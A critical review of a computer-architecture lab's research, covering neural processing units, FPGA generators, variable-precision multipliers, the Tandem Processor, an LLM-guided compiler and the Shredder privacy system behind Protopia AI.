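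Analog computation sacrifices precision. In *General-Purpose Code Acceleration with Limited-Precision Analog Computation* (2014), St. Amant, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues had to fit every value into a narrow range of voltages and currents, where finer steps are harder to distinguish from noise. They used 8-bit inputs and weights, which allow 256 levels, and at most eight inputs per neuron. Signals between neurons stayed digital, so the circuit had to convert each neuron's inputs to analog and its output back to digital.

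The team gave the compiler a description of these limits. The compiler considered only network shapes that the circuit could run. It trained the networks with 8-bit values and the circuit's imperfect sigmoid, so they could learn weights that partly compensated for the hardware's faults.

In simulation, the analog NPU was 3.3 times as fast as an 8-bit digital one for each call and used about a twelfth of the energy. Whole programs gained much less. Their average speedup rose from 2.5× with the digital NPU to 3.7× with the analog one, and their energy saving rose from 5.1× to 6.3×. An NPU that used no energy would have raised the saving to only 6.5×, because the rest of the program used nearly all the remaining energy.

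Errors stayed below 10% for most programs, but reached 10.2% for one that prices financial options and 19.7% for triangle intersection. A precise digital NPU had an error of 17.6% on triangle intersection in the same study, so the analog circuits were not the main cause. The 2012 paper had reported 7.3% for that program with a network of the same size, so these error rates are not very consistent between studies.

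### What the industry adopted

Nine years later, St. Amant, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2023) wrote in *RETROSPECTIVE* that they had taken several risks at once by relying on machine learning, limited precision and analog circuits when most architects favoured none of them. They thought some of these choices had proved right, but that for analog computing "some of the promise has yet to be fully realized".

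Analog hardware has not spread far beyond neural networks to ordinary code. *DARTH-PUM* (2026), a proposal for computing inside memory chips, describes analog designs of this type as still largely limited to machine learning inference and closely related tasks. The memory can multiply many numbers at once, but the other steps need separate digital circuits, which are hard to fit alongside it.

Limited precision has done far better. AI chips routinely calculate with short, rounded numbers, which need smaller multipliers and less memory. Nvidia's H100 supports 8-bit arithmetic and Blackwell supports 4-bit, whereas scientific programs typically use 32 or 64 bits. Rounding errors are also easier to manage than Truffle's because rounding follows fixed rules, so developers can measure its effect on a model before releasing it.

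The Parrot transformation has not become a standard feature of processors or compilers. Many phones and laptops now contain units called "NPUs", which run neural networks that developers built to recognise speech, improve photographs or generate text. With Esmaeilzadeh's NPU, by contrast, the programmer wrote an ordinary function and might never have seen the network that replaced it.

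## Hardware, compilers and privacy for machine learning

The NPU used a neural network to speed up an ordinary program. By 2016, Esmaeilzadeh's lab had turned to building hardware that speeds up machine learning. He told UC San Diego in 2018 that AI algorithms could not perform well without support from the processor's design because they need so much computation.

### Generating a circuit from a formula

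FPGAs looked promising because they can be reconfigured when the algorithm changes. But designing a circuit for one takes a hardware specialist and a lot of time. In *TABLA*, Mahajan, Park and colleagues (2016) set out to generate the circuit automatically from a few lines of mathematics.

They started from something many learning algorithms have in common. Training a model means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Stochastic gradient descent does this one example at a time:

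new W = W − μ × ∂f/∂W

Here W is the weights, f is the error on the current example, and μ sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∂f/∂W, measures how the error changes as each weight changes. Linear regression, recommender systems, neural networks and several other methods all use this update, with only the gradient differing between them.

Without the term that discourages large weights, the gradient for linear regression is (WX − Y)X, where W is the weight, X is the input and Y is the right answer. If W is 2, X is 3 and Y is 9, the model predicts 6 and the gradient is (6 − 9) × 3 = −9. With a learning rate μ of 0.01, the weight rises to 2.09 and the next prediction for the same input is 6.27, slightly closer to 9.

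With TABLA, the programmer writes only the gradient, which took 17 to 48 lines in the team's tests. The compiler adds the update rule, works out which operations depend on which, and schedules them all in advance, giving priority to those with the longest chain of operations waiting on them. A second program assembles the circuit from templates that hardware experts wrote, leaving out any unit the algorithm doesn't need.

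The team ran five algorithms, each at two sizes, on a $129 FPGA with a power budget of 2 W. On average, the FPGA was 19.4 times as fast as a low-power ARM processor and 2.9 times as fast as an Intel Xeon. Nvidia's Tesla K40, a $5,499 graphics processor (GPU) rated at 235 W, was only 18% faster than the FPGA, which did 33 times as much work per watt. These measurements were made on real hardware, so they are better evidence than the simulations used to evaluate the NPU.

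The FPGA was slower than the Xeon on the larger of the two neural networks, an important failure that the averages hide. It was slower because too many steps had to wait for earlier ones. The GPUs' relative performance also improved as the models grew. Even the larger network had only about 65,000 weights, while a language model the lab used in 2025 has 8 billion.

*From High-Level Deep Neural Models to FPGAs* (Sharma, Park and colleagues, 2016) applied the same template method to running deep neural networks. The fastest FPGA reached a third of the K40's speed but had 1.3 times its performance per watt. *Scale-out acceleration for machine learning* (Park, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to training across many machines.

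### Multipliers that change size

Many multiplications in a neural network work just as well with short numbers. In *Bit Fusion*, Sharma, Park and colleagues (2017) examined eight networks and found that, on average, 97.3% of the multiply-and-add operations needed four bits or fewer. The work of multiplying two numbers grows with the product of their lengths in bits, so a 2-bit multiplication takes about a sixteenth of the work of an 8-bit one.

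The precision needed varies between neural networks and between layers of the same network. A chip with only 8-bit multipliers wastes most of its circuitry on layers that need only 2 bits, while one with only 2-bit multipliers loses accuracy on layers that need 8.

Bit Fusion builds all its multipliers from small units called BitBricks, each of which multiplies two 2-bit numbers. To multiply 11 by 6, the hardware splits each 4-bit number into two halves. In binary, 11 is 10 11, or 2 × 4 + 3, and 6 is 01 10, or 1 × 4 + 2. Four BitBricks then work at once:

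- 2 × 1 = 2, shifted left four places to make 32
- 2 × 2 = 4, shifted two places to make 16
- 3 × 1 = 3, shifted two places to make 12
- 3 × 2 = 6, not shifted

The total is 66. If a layer needs only 2-bit numbers, the same four BitBricks skip the shifts and do four separate multiplications. A group of 16 can do one 8-bit multiplication or sixteen 2-bit ones. An instruction at the start of each layer sets how the BitBricks are grouped.

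The main comparison was with Eyeriss, an accelerator that always uses 16-bit numbers. With the same arithmetic area, clock speed and 45 nm process, Bit Fusion was 3.9 times as fast and used 5.1 times less energy. Much of the energy saving came from memory, since shorter numbers mean fewer bits to move. Bit Fusion was also 2.6 times as fast as Stripes, a design that can vary the precision of the weights but not of the inputs.

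The gain over Eyeriss ranged from 13× on a small image network to 1.9× on AlexNet and ResNet-18, the two largest networks. Those two needed wider layers to stay accurate at low precision, and widening them quadrupled the number of multiplications.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated that a 16 nm version would run 16% slower than Nvidia's Titan Xp GPU while drawing 0.9 W to the GPU's 250 W. I don't put much weight on a comparison like that.

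The 250 W figure is a power rating, not a measurement, and Esmaeilzadeh's 2011 tests had shown that chips can draw far less power than their ratings. The GPU also ran 8-bit networks, while Bit Fusion ran versions that other researchers had trained for lower precision. Bit Fusion's figures come from circuit synthesis and simulation, not from a manufactured chip.

### The operations everyone neglected

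Designs like Bit Fusion were based on the observation that multiplications and additions made up more than 99% of a network's operations. In the 2024 paper *Tandem Processor*, Ghodrati, Kinzer and colleagues wrote that researchers, "including ourselves", had focused too heavily on matrix multiplication and overlooked other operations.

Amdahl's law explains why operations other than matrix multiplication began to matter. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 90 out of 100 units of running time, and a new chip does it ten times as fast. It now takes 9 units, while the other operations still take 10, which is more than half of the new total.

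These other operations had also become more varied. VGG-16, an image network from 2014, uses three types of them, and language models such as GPT-2 use about ten. One example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. Most do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so memory limits their speed. On one conventional design, these operations took 81% of the running time of EfficientNet, an image network.

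Designers usually handled such operations by building a dedicated circuit for each, which doesn't help when a new operation appears, or by sending the data to a general-purpose processor and back, which is slow. The Tandem Processor is a compromise. It sits beside the matrix unit and performs only simple arithmetic and logic on long rows of numbers. Software can combine these steps into new operations. Its memory access is specialised. The hardware keeps track of loops and addresses itself, and it has no register file, the small store that an ordinary core loads numbers into before using them. It takes the matrix unit's output in small blocks, so both units can work at the same time.

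Across seven networks, the design was 2.7 times as fast as one that paired dedicated circuits with a processor outside the chip, and it used 20.6 times less energy. Compared with a stronger baseline, a general-purpose vector unit on the same chip like the one in Google's AI chips, it was 2.6 times as fast but used only 1.4 times less energy. The larger energy saving came mostly from not sending data off the chip.

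The Tandem Processor is part of GeneSys, the lab's open-source system for generating accelerators. A user chooses the accelerator's size and configuration, and GeneSys supplies the hardware design, a compiler and testing tools. GeneSys continues the idea behind TABLA, but its accelerators are programmable, so one chip can run many networks. *VeriGOOD-ML*, a 2021 paper by Esmaeilzadeh, Ghodrati and colleagues, was an intermediate step that described generating a hardware design from a standard model file "with no human in the loop". Priebe writes that the lab has sent a finished GeneSys design for manufacture and has also run GeneSys on Amazon's cloud FPGAs.

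Two other papers from 2024 addressed the overhead of moving data. When an application uses several accelerators in turn, a general-purpose processor often has to copy and convert the data between them. The lab's "data motion acceleration" uses specialised hardware to do this instead. The other paper concerned serverless computing, in which a cloud provider starts a short program on request and often has to fetch its data over a network. Putting a small accelerator inside the storage device avoids much of that traffic. Both papers follow the same reasoning as the Tandem Processor, which is that the delays around an accelerator take up a larger share of the total time as the accelerator gets faster.

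### A language model inside the compiler

A neural network can run several times faster or slower on the same chip depending on how the compiler arranges the work. The compiler can split a large matrix into tiles that fit in fast memory, merge two loops into one, or spread a loop over several cores. These changes affect the speed but not the results. The benefit of one change often depends on the changes before it, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

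TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, uses evolutionary search, making random changes to good versions of the code and keeping the best. Tang and colleagues replaced the random changes with suggestions from a language model, which in most tests was OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini. The model receives the current code, the two versions before it, their predicted speeds and a list of permitted changes, then suggests what to do next. If the suggestion is invalid, the compiler picks a permitted change at random.

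A method called Monte Carlo tree search decides which version to work on. Each version is a branch of a tree, with a score of

W/N + √2 × √(ln Nₚ / N)

where W is the version's total reward so far, N is the number of visits to it and Nₚ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours versions that have done well, and the second favours those the search has barely explored. Suppose the parent has had 25 visits. A version with an average reward of 0.6 after 20 visits scores about 1.17, and one with an average of 0.5 after 5 visits scores about 1.63, so the search tries the second.

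A separate learned model predicts the rewards by estimating each candidate's speed, as is standard in this field, because running every candidate on a real processor would take too long.

The table gives the results for the whole of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. Speedups are relative to the code before optimisation.

| Processor | TVM: samples | TVM: speedup | Reasoning Compiler: samples | Reasoning Compiler: speedup |
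|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Graviton2 | 4,560 | 3.7× | 1,440 | 5.1× |
| AMD EPYC 7R13 | 410 | 2.0× | 140 | 2.2× |
| Apple M2 Pro | 4,820 | 2.2× | 1,770 | 3.9× |
| Intel Core i9 | 3,800 | 2.2× | 720 | 4.9× |
| Intel Xeon E3 | 4,640 | 5.0× | 670 | 5.0× |
| Geometric mean | | 2.8× | | 4.0× |

The finished code was therefore about 1.4 times as fast as TVM's on average and took roughly a quarter as many samples to produce. On five individual layers from four networks, the average speedup was 5.0×, against 2.7× for TVM, which used 5.8 times as many samples. The paper's headline 10.8-fold gain in "sample efficiency" is the product of the speed and sample advantages on those layers.

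The number of samples doesn't measure time or money, and each of the new compiler's samples can involve a call to a language model. The tests also covered only general-purpose processors, while most large language models run on GPUs or other accelerators. The result is good evidence that a language model can guide this kind of search, but weaker evidence about the cost of running AI in a data centre. The lab has continued this work with MOSAIC, the compiler's 2026 successor.

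### Whether specialised chips run out too

Specialised hardware was one of Esmaeilzadeh's responses to the 2011 forecast. In 2019, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University argued that specialisation has its own limit, which they called the "accelerator wall". They summarised their argument on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects.

Their method separates a chip's gains due to better transistors from those due to better design. If a new accelerator is four times as fast as the old one, and its transistors alone would have made it three times as fast, the design contributed a factor of 1.33. By this measure, recent chips for graphics, video decoding and Bitcoin mining had gained little from design. There are only so many good ways to arrange a fixed computation, and engineers find most of them early. This happens soonest with stable, highly parallel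 tasks, which are also the tasks that suit accelerators best.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff made an exception for deep learning, where design was still bringing gains. Bit Fusion is an example, since it beat Eyeriss with the same area and the same transistors. But the gains from lowering precision are limited. Nvidia's chips already support 4-bit arithmetic, and halving the precision twice more would leave a single bit per number.

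The field has remained open to new designs because neural networks keep changing. The Tandem Processor achieved a large gain in 2024 because language models had introduced operations that older accelerators handled badly. Such changes can also make a specialised chip obsolete. Semiconductor Engineering's *A New Era For Co-Processing* includes a warning that a network might not run at all on hardware that lacks the right operators. It also quotes Arm's chief executive, Rene Haas, who says that AI agents are creating a bottleneck in ordinary processors. Arm has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such processors.

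The wall therefore looks real for any fixed computation, and machine learning has avoided it so far because neural networks keep changing. This supports Esmaeilzadeh's preference for generators and compilers over single chips, since they make it easier to redesign hardware when the networks change. The wall remains, though, and should apply to neural networks too if they ever settle into a stable form.

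### Shredder and Protopia AI

Many people run AI models on someone else's servers, which means sending their data there. Shredder, a system that Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah, Esmaeilzadeh and four co-authors presented in 2020, reduces how much that data reveals. The user's device runs the first layers of a neural network, adds noise to the result and sends it to the server, which runs the remaining layers.

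Shredder learns what noise to add, because ordinary random noise would ruin the answers. Its training process penalises wrong answers and rewards stronger noise. The network's weights stay the same, so the method works with an already trained model.

The team measured privacy by mutual information, which is how much the transmitted data reveals, on average, about the original input. In tests on six networks for images and text, Shredder reduced mutual information by about 75% and accuracy by less than 2%.

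Shredder's measure, mutual information, is an average, so it can't guarantee that any particular person's data is safe. A system that sent one photograph in four untouched and destroyed the other three would also cut mutual information by about 75%. The measure also doesn't distinguish between harmless details and sensitive ones, so the remaining quarter could include a face. Unlike differential privacy, a stricter standard, it doesn't limit how much any one person's data can affect what an observer sees.

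Esmaeilzadeh and a long-time friend, Eiman Ebrahimi, incorporated Protopia AI in 2021. dblp's *BibTeX records* list Ebrahimi as a co-author of Planaria, a 2020 design from Esmaeilzadeh's lab that lets several neural networks share one accelerator. Kimberley Clementi, who profiled the company for UC San Diego in about 2022, wrote that Esmaeilzadeh had not planned to start a business. At the time, Ebrahimi was chief executive and Esmaeilzadeh was chief technology officer. Esmaeilzadeh described the company's software as "literally a translation of a research project".

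That software, Stained Glass, garbles each record before it goes to an AI model. The company says that models can still make accurate predictions from the garbled data, that the most sensitive data never leaves the device, and that the method can hide traits such as race and gender. These claims go further than the Shredder paper, which showed only that less information leaves the device. Gartner, a technology research firm, gave Protopia a "Cool Vendor" award, which recognises an interesting product but is not a test of its privacy.

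In the same profile, Esmaeilzadeh said that AI services in homes, offices and social media are "literally preying on our data". Ebrahimi, whose concern was narrower, said that organisations are responsible for the data they collect but pass it to outside providers for whom privacy is not a priority. Both men had a product to sell to those organisations, though Shredder had addressed the same problem before the company existed.
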